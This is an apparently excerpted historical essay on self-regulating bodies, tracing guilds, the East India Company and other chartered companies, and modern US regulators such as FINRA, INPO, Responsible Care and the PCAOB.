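Only a quarter of the English guilds that existed in 1500 survived to 1600. Competition from the countryside was one reason. Another was that Henry VIII dissolved the guilds in the 1530s and 1540s, because they mixed religion with business and because he wanted their property, and many never returned. The London companies survived but gradually stopped regulating their trades and became social clubs and business networks. In a sample of 850 merchants active in London in the late seventeenth century, only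 38 per cent had joined a company, so most evidently thought they could do business without one. Craftsmen, who were not in the sample, may have joined more often.

In central Europe the same competition had a different result, because governments extended the guilds' authority. When work moved to the villages, town guilds asked the state for protection and paid for it. In 1669 a Württemberg town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's yearly wage for letting a female servant weave. In 1662 a count's court in Bohemia fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild. Rural craftsmen in these regions often formed guilds of their own to defend themselves. Every year from 1598 to 1760, one German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings on lobbying and disputes with outsiders.

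A state could protect a guild only within its own borders. In the Rhineland, where territories were small, an entrepreneur blocked by a guild in one state could get a factory permit from a neighbouring one, and the region was among the first in the German lands to adopt English textile machinery. Austria, Bavaria and Württemberg were larger or more uniformly governed, and their guilds used state power to keep new techniques out well into the nineteenth century. Saxony was larger than the Rhineland territories but also adopted the new machines early, and its rulers had been weakening guilds since the sixteenth century.

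Scholars still debate why English and Dutch governments stopped selling privileges earlier than others. Ogilvie's likely reasons include parliaments that limited what rulers could grant, competition between towns, and governments that had learned to tax and borrow more widely and so needed the guilds' money less. In France, the finance minister Turgot tried to abolish the guilds in 1776 and failed. He had warned the king that people at the palace earned a lot from lawsuits between guilds. The revolutionary government abolished the guilds in 1791, and tens of thousands of men and women applied to work in trades that had been closed to them. French armies then carried abolition into the Low Countries and parts of Italy and Germany. Austria, Spain and many German states kept their guilds until the 1860s or later.

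## Chartered companies, 1600 to 1924

On the last day of 1600, Elizabeth I granted a charter to a group of London merchants who wanted to buy pepper and spices in Asia. A charter gives a private body rights that other people lack. This one made the merchants a single legal person, the East India Company, and barred all other English subjects from trading anywhere between the Cape of Good Hope and the Strait of Magellan, including all of Asia. The grant ran for fifteen years, but the crown could end it on two years' notice if it proved harmful to the country, according to *Founding of the English East India Company and early settlements*.

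The members of a merchant guild each traded for themselves, and the guild's monopoly stopped near the town boundary. The East India Company soon became a joint-stock company, in which investors pool their money and share the profits while hired agents do the trading. The company therefore both made the rules for English trade with Asia and was the only firm allowed to take part in it. Its rules mainly affected its employees and the merchants it excluded, who had no vote unless they owned stock.

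*Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) shows that the English East India Company's charters gave it much more power than guilds, which could fine and expel members. From the start it could make laws and punish offenders, as long as its rules did not conflict with English law. In 1661 Charles II let it raise its own troops and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers. He later gave it Bombay, which he had received from Portugal as part of his wife's dowry, and in 1677 he allowed it to mint coins. The commentary on the *Charter of the East India Company* points out that the English were at a disadvantage because the Dutch East India Company had explicit powers of war and diplomacy from its founding in 1602. The Hanseatic League had also fought wars, but its members were town governments, whereas these companies belonged to private investors.

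### Two rulers, two bargains

An English charter had no force in India. The Mughal emperor ruled most of the subcontinent, and foreign merchants needed a farman, an imperial order permitting them to trade. The company's directors told their agents to take these grants only in the company's name, not the English nation's. Srivastava, following the historian Philip Stern, sees this as a way to keep English officials from claiming authority over the company in Asia. It also helped the company commercially, because a competitor with a new English charter would have to seek its own grants from the Mughal court.

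The English crown tolerated the East India Company's independence because the company paid customs duties, lent money and supplied saltpetre for gunpowder. The Mughals saw it as one of several groups of foreign traders, useful for the silver they brought. In 1686 the company went to war with the empire over its trading terms and lost, and in 1690 it paid a fine of 150,000 rupees to recover its trading rights. Five years later an English pirate, Henry Every, plundered a ship belonging to the emperor Aurangzeb that was carrying pilgrims home from Mecca. Mughal officers locked up the company's staff in Surat, although the company had nothing to do with Every, much as Edward IV had treated the Hanseatic merchants in London.

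Neither ruler thought the company had any natural right to its position, and the directors knew it. In 1689 they wrote that without their own revenue in India they were only "a great number of Interlopers" with a royal charter, able to trade where nobody powerful wanted to stop them. Interlopers were English merchants who traded in Asia without the company's permission.

### Agents and interlopers

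The company had trouble controlling even its own employees. A letter to India and the reply took about ten months, so agents acted before they could get approval. They were also badly paid. Ilbert (1922) reports in *The Government of India* that in the early eighteenth century a junior clerk with five years' service earned £10 a year, and a member of a governing council £80. The directors made up for the low pay by letting staff trade within Asia on their own account. Dismissal ended this private trade, so it was a serious threat, and in 1732 the directors dismissed the entire council in Bengal.

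The threat of dismissal weakened once agents could take more than a career's private trade was worth, because an agent who could retire to England on one present had little reason to fear losing his post. After 1757, the company's soldiers could install and remove the rulers of Bengal. A parliamentary committee counted £5,940,987 in presents from Bengal's princes and other inhabitants over ten years, excluding what the company's commander, Robert Clive, received after his victory at Plassey.

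The company used force against interlopers, and English courts could do little about it. Thomas Skinner sent a ship to Asia in 1657, when, by his account, the trade was open to everyone. The company's agents claimed that he owed the company money, seized his ship and goods, assaulted him in his warehouse on Sumatra and took a small island from him. The crown tried and failed to make the company compensate him, and in 1665 the crown asked the judges whether he could sue. They answered that the ordinary courts could compensate him for the assault and the goods but not for the warehouse and the island, presumably because they would not decide who owned land abroad.

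The House of Lords then awarded Skinner £5,000. The company complained to the House of Commons, where some members were shareholders, that the Lords had no right to hear the case and had refused the company time to fetch witnesses from Asia. *Proceedings in Parliament (1668-81)* shows how quickly the dispute grew. The Commons resolved that anyone who helped carry out the Lords' judgment was betraying the liberties of the English people. The Lords fined Sir Samuel Bernardiston, who had helped present the company's petition. In a debate reproduced by British History Online, one member of the Commons wondered whether every London company would now want a member of Parliament to protect it.

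In 1670 Charles II ordered his records of Skinner's case erased and asked both houses of Parliament to erase theirs. Paley (2017), in *Peers, Politics and the Price of Pepper*, adds that presbyterians had exploited the quarrel to block a new law against their religious meetings, though she thinks this explains only part of the quarrel. Skinner seems never to have received the money.

Skinner's case had not settled whether the monopoly was legal. In the early 1680s the Admiralty stopped a ship belonging to another interloper, Thomas Sandys, on the Thames, and the company sued him. Sandys did not deny that he was bound for Asia, but argued that the common law entitled him to trade there and that a charter creating a monopoly was void. His lawyers said that the king had turned the company into "a sort of republic for the management of trade". The company replied that it, not the crown, paid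 for the forts, troops and diplomacy that made the trade possible. In later suits it asked interlopers to contribute to those costs.

The court of King's Bench ruled for the company in 1685. Chief Justice Jeffreys held that the king controlled foreign trade as he controlled war and peace, and the title page of his printed judgment, *The Argument of the Lord Chief Justice*, stated that the court had "adjudged good" the company's patent. But Pettigrew and Van Cleve, in *Parting Companies*, point out that the company had asked only for damages and had carefully avoided asking whether it could seize ships or imprison people. Jeffreys said it would be hard to defend all of those powers, and another senior judge had called the seizure clause the "weakest clause in the patent". Even so, forty-five traders soon asked the king to pardon them for breaking the monopoly.

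### The rival company of 1698

Charles II and James II had protected the company by royal prerogative, the powers that a monarch could use without Parliament. After the revolution of 1688 removed James, judges were less helpful to the company. Sir John Holt, the new chief justice, had defended the company's charter in the Sandys case, but he refused to treat a seizure by one of the company's courts as final. Sandys later won damages because his ship had been stopped. In 1694 the Commons resolved that all English subjects had an equal right to trade with the East Indies unless Parliament forbade it.

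William III continued to support the company because he needed money and saltpetre for his war with France, and in 1693 he gave it a new charter that kept its powers of enforcement. The company had also been buying support. In 1695 a parliamentary committee questioned Sir Basil Firebrace, a former interloper, about his dealings with Sir Thomas Cooke, the company's governor. According to the journal of the House of Lords, Firebrace received £10,000 shortly before the charter passed. He received another £30,000 for "Favours and Services done", through a contract that guaranteed him £150 for stock whose price had since fallen to £100. The journal of the House of Commons records a payment to a man named Powell because he had influence among the interlopers.

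In 1698 the government needed £2 million. The company offered £700,000, and a group that included many of its opponents offered the whole sum. Parliament let the lenders form a new East India company and gave the old one three years to wind up its affairs. The old company bought £315,000 of the new one's stock, which entitled it to keep trading. In India, the two companies' agents bid against each other for the same cloth. The new company's ambassador, Sir William Norris, spent many months trying to get a grant from Aurangzeb, who wanted a guarantee against English pirates that Norris could not give. The old company still had its forts and its Mughal grants. The two agreed to merge in 1702, and the lord treasurer, Sidney Godolphin, settled the final terms in 1708.

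Pettigrew and Van Cleve conclude that most of the company's leading opponents had wanted a share of the monopoly all along. Once they could buy into the company, they had good reason to want the monopoly strongly enforced. The government also gained a large lender whose privileges now rested on an Act of Parliament.

The Royal African Company, which held a similar English monopoly over trade with West Africa, including the slave trade, had lost much the same legal battles. In 1698 Parliament opened the trade to anyone who paid a 10 per cent duty, which it stopped collecting after 1712. Pettigrew and Van Cleve attribute the two companies' different fortunes partly to politics in England, where colonial planters wanted more slaves at lower prices, and partly to conditions abroad. In India the East India Company could attract merchants who wanted protection, and Madras grew from a few thousand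 people to nearly a hundred thousand. On the West African coast many small states dealt with many European buyers, and no ruler needed a lasting alliance with the Royal African Company. Private slavers soon outnumbered the company's ships, with nineteen voyages to its eight in one year, and English ships carried more Africans into slavery as a result of the weaker monopoly.

### Bengal and the loss of independence

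The East India Company's army won control of Bengal, one of India's richest provinces, at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764. In 1765 the emperor Shah Alam II, whom the company had defeated at Buxar, granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The company took the revenue and ran the army, while the nawab, a provincial ruler whom it now paid a pension, remained responsible for criminal justice. Nobody asked the people taxed for their consent. Srivastava puts their number at ten million, twice the population of England, while Clive told Parliament it was twenty million.

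Ilbert says that the famine of 1770, early in the company's rule, killed more than a third of Bengal's people, though some later historians argue for a much lower toll. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the directors that tax receipts had not fallen with the population because collectors had "violently kept up" the revenue to its former level. The directors in London were still declaring dividends of 12 and 12½ per cent.

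Shareholders had been demanding higher dividends since news of the 1765 grant arrived. Parliament reacted in 1767 by capping the dividend at 10 per cent and letting the company keep its Indian territory for the time being in return for £400,000 a year. Ministers wrongly assumed that the company was making enormous profits. Its employees were making them, while wars and debts were ruining the company. In July 1772 the directors admitted that the company was £1,293,000 short of what it needed for the next three months.

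Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773, by Ilbert's account (Srivastava gives £1.5 million), and capped its dividend at 6 per cent until it repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of the same year ended the directors' freedom to choose their own government in Bengal by naming a governor-general and four councillors whom they could not dismiss for five years. It also set up a royal court in Calcutta, banned employees from accepting presents, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about revenue and government. Parliament explained in the Act's preamble that the company's charter powers had lacked "sufficient force and efficacy to prevent various abuses". The directors protested that Parliament was annihilating their authority.

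Parliament still avoided deciding who was sovereign in Bengal. Ilbert describes the emperor's remaining authority as a shadow "with which potent conjuring tricks could be performed". When British law got in the way, the company's officers could claim to be acting for the emperor. The new royal court added to the uncertainty. In 1775 it hanged Nandakumar, an Indian official who had accused Hastings of taking bribes, for forgery under an English statute of 1728. Senior judges in India later held that the statute had never applied in Calcutta. When the court's officers tried to serve a writ on a landholder, Hastings's council sent soldiers to drive them off. Parliament sided with the council in 1781.

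By 1782 two parliamentary committees had condemned the company's rule in India, and the Commons wanted Hastings recalled. The shareholders voted to keep him. Charles James Fox then introduced a bill to give control of India, including appointments, to commissioners named in the bill. The king had it defeated in the Lords and dismissed the government. William Pitt's India Act of 1784 left appointments with the company but created a Board of Control, made up of ministers and other royal advisers, which could read the company's papers, rewrite the directors' dispatches and send orders without their consent. Shareholders could no longer overturn a decision that the Board had approved. Parliament also condemned schemes of conquest in India and required the governor-general to get authority from London before starting a war. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, annexed large territories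 anyway and ran up heavy debts.

Ilbert generalized from these years that when a chartered company takes on territorial rule on a large scale, the government soon has to accept financial responsibility for it and control it directly. In this case, the request for a loan came seven years after the grant of the taxes.

The East India Company next lost its monopoly on trade with India. Napoleon had closed European ports to British goods, and British merchants wanted access to Asia instead. The company argued that it could not govern India without its trading profits, but its accounts were so confused that nobody could tell whether the India trade made a profit. In 1813 Parliament opened that trade to all British subjects, let the company keep its monopolies on tea and on trade with China, and declared the crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over the Indian territories.

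The company relied on opium, which the Chinese government had banned, to help pay for tea. It controlled opium production in Bengal and sold the drug at auction in Calcutta to private merchants, who smuggled it into China. Because its own ships carried none, the company could profit from the smuggling without risking its permission to trade at Canton.

When the charter came up for renewal in 1833, free traders were strong in the newly reformed House of Commons. The *Government of India Act, 1833* ended the company's China and tea monopolies from April 1834 and required it to close its commercial business. The company continued to govern India, now in trust for the crown. Indian taxpayers compensated its shareholders with a guaranteed £630,000 a year, although the lost business had never belonged to India. In 1853 Parliament took away most of the directors' power over appointments and opened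 the Indian civil service to competitive examination.

In 1857 Indian soldiers of the company's Bengal army mutinied, and much of northern India rose with them. Rebels killed British civilians, and British forces burned villages and carried out mass executions. Parliament, where no Indian had a vote, blamed the company's government and in 1858 transferred its territories, powers and army to the crown. The company then did little more than pay dividends until 1874, when Parliament dissolved it and the government redeemed its stock at £200 for every £100.

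### Why companies came to govern

Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) argues that the East India Company was a government long before Plassey, whereas historians used to describe it as a trading firm that acquired an empire almost by accident. It collected taxes, dealt with public health, founded settlements and fought wars, and its leaders wrote seriously about what rulers and subjects owed each other. Kings, towns and corporations commonly held overlapping public powers in the seventeenth century, so this was less strange then than it now sounds. A review in *Reviews in History* found Stern's evidence compelling. According to Raianu's (2025) summary of the book's ending, this layered sovereignty gave way in the early nineteenth century, when a centralising British state began to take over the empire.

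Phillips and Sharman's *Outsourcing Empire* asks why several European rulers created chartered companies and why some companies did so much better than others. Their starting point is that a seventeenth-century state could not afford to fight and govern on the other side of the world, but private investors would pay for it in return for a monopoly and the powers to defend it. A review from the Independent Institute highlights two reasons they give for the companies' decline, the rising cost of keeping power and new ideas about who should hold it.

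Stern, Phillips and Sharman agree that the companies governed, but disagree about where their authority came from. Phillips and Sharman emphasise delegation, in which rulers lent companies powers to solve a problem. Stern thinks the charter was only one source of the East India Company's authority, and the company built up the rest through its dealings with Asian rulers and the people in its settlements. The company's insistence on holding Mughal grants in its own name supports him. On the other hand, it needed William III and then Parliament to save its monopoly in England. The Royal African Company also failed with very similar English powers, and its failure is easier to explain by comparing companies than by studying one.

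Srivastava's position lies between them. Using the records of 16,740 meetings of the company's directors and shareholders, she argues that the company first treated its sovereignty as a loan from the crown and, after conquering Bengal, came to claim it as its own right. In 1698 the directors had defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", and by 1773 they spoke only of rights. This is weak evidence that their beliefs had changed, since in 1773 they still relied on the charter and were trying to keep control of appointments. Hastings's claim that his powers over Benares came from Mughal law and not from any Act of Parliament is better evidence. The prosecutor Edmund Burke read it out at Hastings's impeachment trial, which lasted from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal, and answered that no legitimate government could delegate absolute power to anyone.

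### The Niger

Britain returned to chartered companies in the 1880s, when its government wanted African territory without paying to administer it. George Goldie had merged the British firms trading on the lower Niger and bought out their French competitors. His agents collected hundreds of treaties, many on standard forms in which local rulers permanently ceded their whole territory to the company. Probably few of the signatories understood them that way. In 1886 the crown chartered the business, soon renamed the Royal Niger Company, and let it govern, collect customs duties and keep an armed force. Ilbert notes that charters of this period reserved the crown's supremacy, so the ambiguity Hastings had exploited was gone.

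But the company was now also subject to international law. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, the European powers had agreed to let ships of all nations navigate the Niger freely and to grant no company exclusive navigation rights there. The charter also forbade a trade monopoly, but the company used its power to regulate to create one. It required ships to stop at its own ports, charged high duties and sold expensive trading licences. These charges put competitors at a disadvantage because the company in effect paid its own to itself.

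The rules ruined the African traders of Brass, in the Niger delta, who had long bought palm oil upriver and now had to buy licences as foreigners. In January 1895 more than a thousand of their men attacked the company's port at Akassa, killed many of its African workers and carried off others, some of whom they later killed. The Royal Navy burned their town of Nembe in response. Sir John Kirk, whom the British government sent to investigate, agreed that the company's rules had practically shut the Brass traders out of their markets, but the government did little for them.

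French expeditions claimed the right of free navigation on the Niger, and France disputed whether the Royal Niger Company's treaties gave it any real control inland. In 1897 French troops occupied Bussa, which the company claimed. The company's small force could defeat African states, and it attacked Bida and Ilorin that year, but it was no match for a European power. The British government had to raise a new regional force at public expense and negotiate with France, and the two governments drew a border in 1898. On 1 January 1900 the crown took over the company's territory and paid £865,000 in compensation. The company kept its trading business and half of future mining royalties from part of the territory.

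### The British South Africa Company

Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company received its charter in October 1889. It relied on a concession that Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, had signed a year earlier in return for rifles and a monthly payment. The document gave Rhodes's agents rights to minerals, not to land or government. Lobengula soon disowned it and wrote to Queen Victoria that the agents had deceived him. The company sent settlers and armed police into neighbouring Mashonaland in 1890 and invaded Lobengula's kingdom in 1893, promising each volunteer 6,000 acres and a share of the captured cattle.

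The company lost much of its freedom within a few years. At the end of 1895 its administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, led a private invasion of the Transvaal, an independent Boer republic, and surrendered within days. The Ndebele and then the Shona rose against the company in 1896, while many of its police were away because of the raid. Imperial troops helped put down the risings, and soldiers dynamited caves where Shona families had taken refuge. In 1898 the British government placed its own commissioner in the territory, which settlers called Rhodesia, and created a legislative council with some elected members.

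The settlers wanted the land and the government for themselves, and they became the company's most effective opponents. In 1918 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the highest court for the empire, ruled that Southern Rhodesia's unassigned land belonged to the crown, not the company. It also rejected the claim on behalf of the African inhabitants. This left the company with an administration to pay for and no land to sell on its own account. In a 1922 referendum, an almost entirely white electorate voted 8,774 to 5,989 for self-government over joining South Africa.

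Britain annexed Southern Rhodesia in September 1923 and took over Northern Rhodesia in April 1924. It paid the British South Africa Company £3.75 million. The company paid its shareholders their first dividend in 1924, after it had stopped governing, and continued to collect royalties on Northern Rhodesia's copper until 1964.

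## Self-regulators under one national government, 1938 to 2026

Securities dealers in the United States first wrote binding rules for their trade under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which let industries draft codes that the president could turn into law. The Supreme Court struck down the codes in 1935, in a case about Brooklyn poultry sellers. In 1936 it struck down a law that let the larger coal producers fix wages for the rest, calling this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave private firms power over their competitors.

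In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let dealers who traded shares outside the stock exchanges form an association that could make rules and punish members. The act placed the association under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the securities markets. The association therefore had a supervisor from the start, whereas chartered companies had usually governed for years before Parliament looked closely at their affairs.

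### Stockbrokers

Dealers set up the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 1939, and no other association has ever registered to regulate brokers in general. Membership was legally voluntary, but the Act allowed the association to forbid its members from giving outsiders trade discounts, so outside dealers had to pay the retail price for securities they hoped to resell at that price. From 1964 the SEC directly supervised firms that did not join. In 1983 Congress abolished that alternative and required nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join.

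In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 brokers. Its staff examine firms and bring charges before a panel, normally a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm or broker, who can appeal to FINRA's own appeal council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can reduce or cancel a penalty on appeal but cannot increase it. It must also approve FINRA's rules, apart from minor ones that take effect on filing. Some people now want to copy FINRA for AI companies.

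Fines let a body punish offences that don't deserve expulsion. In the earlier example, a rule costs the firm 40 a year. If the firm risks only a fine, breaking the rule saves 40 now and brings a one-in-five chance of the fine next year, which the firm counts at nine-tenths of its value. It obeys if the fine is at least 40 / (0.9 × 0.2), or about 222. A member of a voluntary club might resign before paying that much, but a broker that leaves FINRA has to stop dealing with the public. FINRA depends heavily on that threat to collect its fines, because a federal appeals court held in 2011 that it could not sue for them. Someone who has already left the industry therefore has much less reason to pay.

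In the early 1990s NASD also owned Nasdaq, the electronic market where many of its largest members traded. Dealers there earned the spread, the gap between the price at which they bought a share and the price at which they sold it. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. The finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz compared 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks with quotes for similar stocks on the New York and American exchanges. For 70 of the 100, including Apple, Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth, so the spread was at least a quarter. At a quarter, buying and then selling 1,000 shares cost an investor $250 in spread, compared with $125 at an eighth. In their 1994 paper, Christie and Schultz asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

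Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the second day, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The economist Paul Godek later argued that spreads could be wide without collusion. Brokers often sent orders to a favoured dealer who promised to match the best price in the market, so a dealer who quoted a better price won little extra business. That could explain wide spreads, but it can hardly explain why they narrowed overnight. The Justice Department also obtained recordings of traders pressing each other not to narrow spreads. In July 1996 it settled with 24 firms, which agreed to monitor a share of their traders' calls.

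The SEC's own report, published in August 1996, concluded that NASD had known of the pricing convention as early as 1990 and done little about it. The report also found that dealers had too much influence over NASD's committees, and that NASD had been far more eager to pursue small firms whose rapid trading cost the dealers money. NASD accepted a censure and promised to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. It gave people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its boards, brought in professional hearing officers, and moved regulation into a separate subsidiary. It later sold Nasdaq. The SEC also required dealers to display customers' orders that offered a better price than their own.

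The SEC had supervised NASD for more than half a century by then, but two professors with price data noticed the problem before the SEC acted. Supervision was evidently a poor way to detect such problems. Once the facts were public, though, the SEC could reorganise NASD without waiting for its members to agree, and customers kept using the market throughout.

### Nuclear power plants

The operators of American nuclear power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Congress has never given it any legal power. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and can shut them down, while INPO inspects the same plants against standards that often go beyond the law. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the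 operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business.

INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other plants to watch how a plant works. INPO then reports to the company's chief executive and gives the plant a numerical rating. Outsiders do not see the results. Rees describes closed annual meetings at which chief executives learned how their plants compared, and those with poor ratings had to face their peers. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) includes a part on the industry's own work, in which INPO puts its budget at about $110 million and its staff at roughly 375, including employees on loan from members. INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short visits in 2025.

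Members have also instructed INPO to send its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' collective insurer, which looks for problems that could affect whether it will insure a plant, so a bad rating can threaten a plant's insurance as well as embarrass the company. INPO can also bypass a chief executive and go to the company's board. As a last resort, it can suspend the company's membership.

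Zack Pate, the president of INPO, gave an account of events at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, in a letter that the company's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO's inspectors reported declining performance in December 1984. A year later they put the plant in the lowest of five categories, and Pate told the chief executive, James Everett, that its standards were "unacceptably low". The plant moved up one category in late 1986. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to improve conduct in the control room, had first told managers, who did not fix the problem, and had then gone to the NRC.

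The company's investigators heard in interviews about video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The company resisted showing this material to INPO until Pate insisted. The company told the NRC that the problem was mainly at the plant. In January 1988 Pate wrote to a committee of the company's directors that the cause was a defensive head office, which had let operators take the blame. He asked that copies go to the insurer, the plant's co-owners, the NRC's leaders and every director. Austin replied in his covering letter that Pate had raised no new substantive issues and that the company had already hired 29 outsiders. Within months both Austin and Everett had left. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown cost the company about $250 million, and the NRC allowed the plant to restart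 in 1989.

INPO understood the problem early but could not make the company fix it. The company did not act on its warnings for more than two years, and INPO's letter led to the management's removal only after the government had closed the plant. King and Lenox, who contrast INPO with the chemical industry's scheme, report that Rees judged INPO highly successful and credited the NRC with being the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It also helped that there were few companies and that most did not compete with one another, because state regulators set electricity prices. Parts of the industry have since become competitive, but INPO says operators still share information.

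The arrangement relies on secrecy, since managers may speak more freely to inspectors who won't publish their findings. This secrecy disadvantages people living near the plant, who could not have known in January 1986 that it had the worst rating. INPO now says that if it learns of a breach of federal rules that the company does not report, it will make sure the NRC is told. INPO's directors nonetheless come from the companies it inspects. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, from 2007, lists a board of twelve chief executives and two presidents of member utilities.

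American nuclear plants have become much safer and more reliable since 1979, but it is uncertain how much INPO contributed. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare, and the NRC tightened its requirements over the same period. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place himself gave the utilities' teams most of the credit.

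### Chemical plants

Researchers can measure the effect of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, more easily because many chemical firms never joined the trade association behind it. King and Lenox had data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. For each year and type of business, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

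The industry as a whole improved faster after the code began, but the acceleration came from non-members, while members improved at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned public attention towards non-members. Members may also have failed to speed up because the code required them to have a programme for reducing waste but set no target, so a company could have complied by using less office paper.

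These comparisons are flawed because firms choose whether to join, and those that join may differ in ways that also affect their pollution. A company with old, dirty equipment might join because it needs help, which would make the code look less effective than it is, while a company that was about to clean up anyway would make it look more effective.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, addressed this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that had no direct effect on the plant being measured. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a participant too, although nothing had changed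 in Louisiana. Comparing plants whose participation depends on conditions at their firm's other plants comes closer to an experiment.

On average, members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants outside the code. All plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so membership set plants back roughly four years. The method assumes that cleaner technology at one of a firm's plants doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the others, which is debatable because spreading good practice was one of the code's aims. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticise the output figures that King and Lenox used to track plant size, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report its output ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80. The two studies differ on how badly members did, but neither found that the code reduced emissions.

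Accidents seem to be an exception. Estimates for the same period suggest that Responsible Care prevented between about 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants. An explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Members therefore had reason to act on safety advice without any threat of punishment, though this is an inference that the estimates do not test.

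The association's representative, Terry Yosie, responded to the criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005, members had to have an outside auditor certify their management systems. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a government report that credits his work with Lenox for directly helping to improve the scheme. He argues that successful schemes need impartial checks, along with pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation.

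The checks alone seem to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other firms at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. One likely reason is that a certifier can confirm that a firm has a management system without checking whether its emissions are falling.

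### Auditors after Enron

American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to have their accounts audited, and the company pays the auditor. Until 2002 the accountants' association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, wrote the auditing standards. From 1977 firms in its program reviewed one another's work every three years, and a Public Oversight Board oversaw the reviews. The profession funded the board, which could not punish anyone. None of the largest firms ever failed a review.

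The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. It had hidden debts in partnerships that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, let it leave off its books. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents. A few weeks after the bankruptcy, Deloitte completed its review of Andersen and found the firm's quality controls adequate.

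The oversight board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002, after the SEC chairman announced a plan for a new private regulator without consulting it. In June the telecommunications company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to hiding billions of dollars in costs. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month. Andersen collapsed that summer, three years before the Supreme Court overturned its conviction for obstructing justice.

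The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private corporation whose five members the SEC appoints. Only two of them may be accountants. The board sets auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and can fine them, subject to SEC review. Companies that issue shares pay most of its costs, so it does not rely on the profession for money. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox later found that more than 600 small auditors left the market between 2002 and 2004, and that those that left had, on average, done worse work than those that stayed.

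Accountants lost control of their regulator, while brokers kept a large share of control over theirs after 1996. The SEC could repair the brokers' existing regulator, whereas the accountants' oversight board had no powers worth keeping. Politics probably mattered as much. Thousands of Enron employees had lost their savings, and WorldCom confessed just before the Senate debated the bill. The new board's position is not entirely safe. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold it into the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision.

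### Private power and the Constitution

A small accounting firm and a campaign group sued to abolish the new audit board. The Constitution's appointments clause requires the president, the courts or heads of departments to appoint federal officers, and the president must be able to supervise them. In 2010 the Supreme Court allowed the board to continue but struck down the rule that the SEC could remove its members only for serious misconduct. All parties agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, despite its private form.

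FINRA calls itself private. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, which dates to Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), a private body may help to govern only if a public agency supervises it. Critics argue that FINRA has too little supervision if it is private, and improperly appointed officers if it is governmental. INPO and Responsible Care avoid both objections because they have no legal power over their members.

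In 2022 FINRA sanctioned Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, and ordered it to stop certain practices. It later accused the firm of ignoring the order and began a fast procedure to expel it. Alpine sued. On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the deadline to request a review had passed. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* notes that FINRA could otherwise continue its case. The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, explains that the court singled out expulsion because an expelled firm must close its securities business, and a later victory at the SEC cannot restore it.

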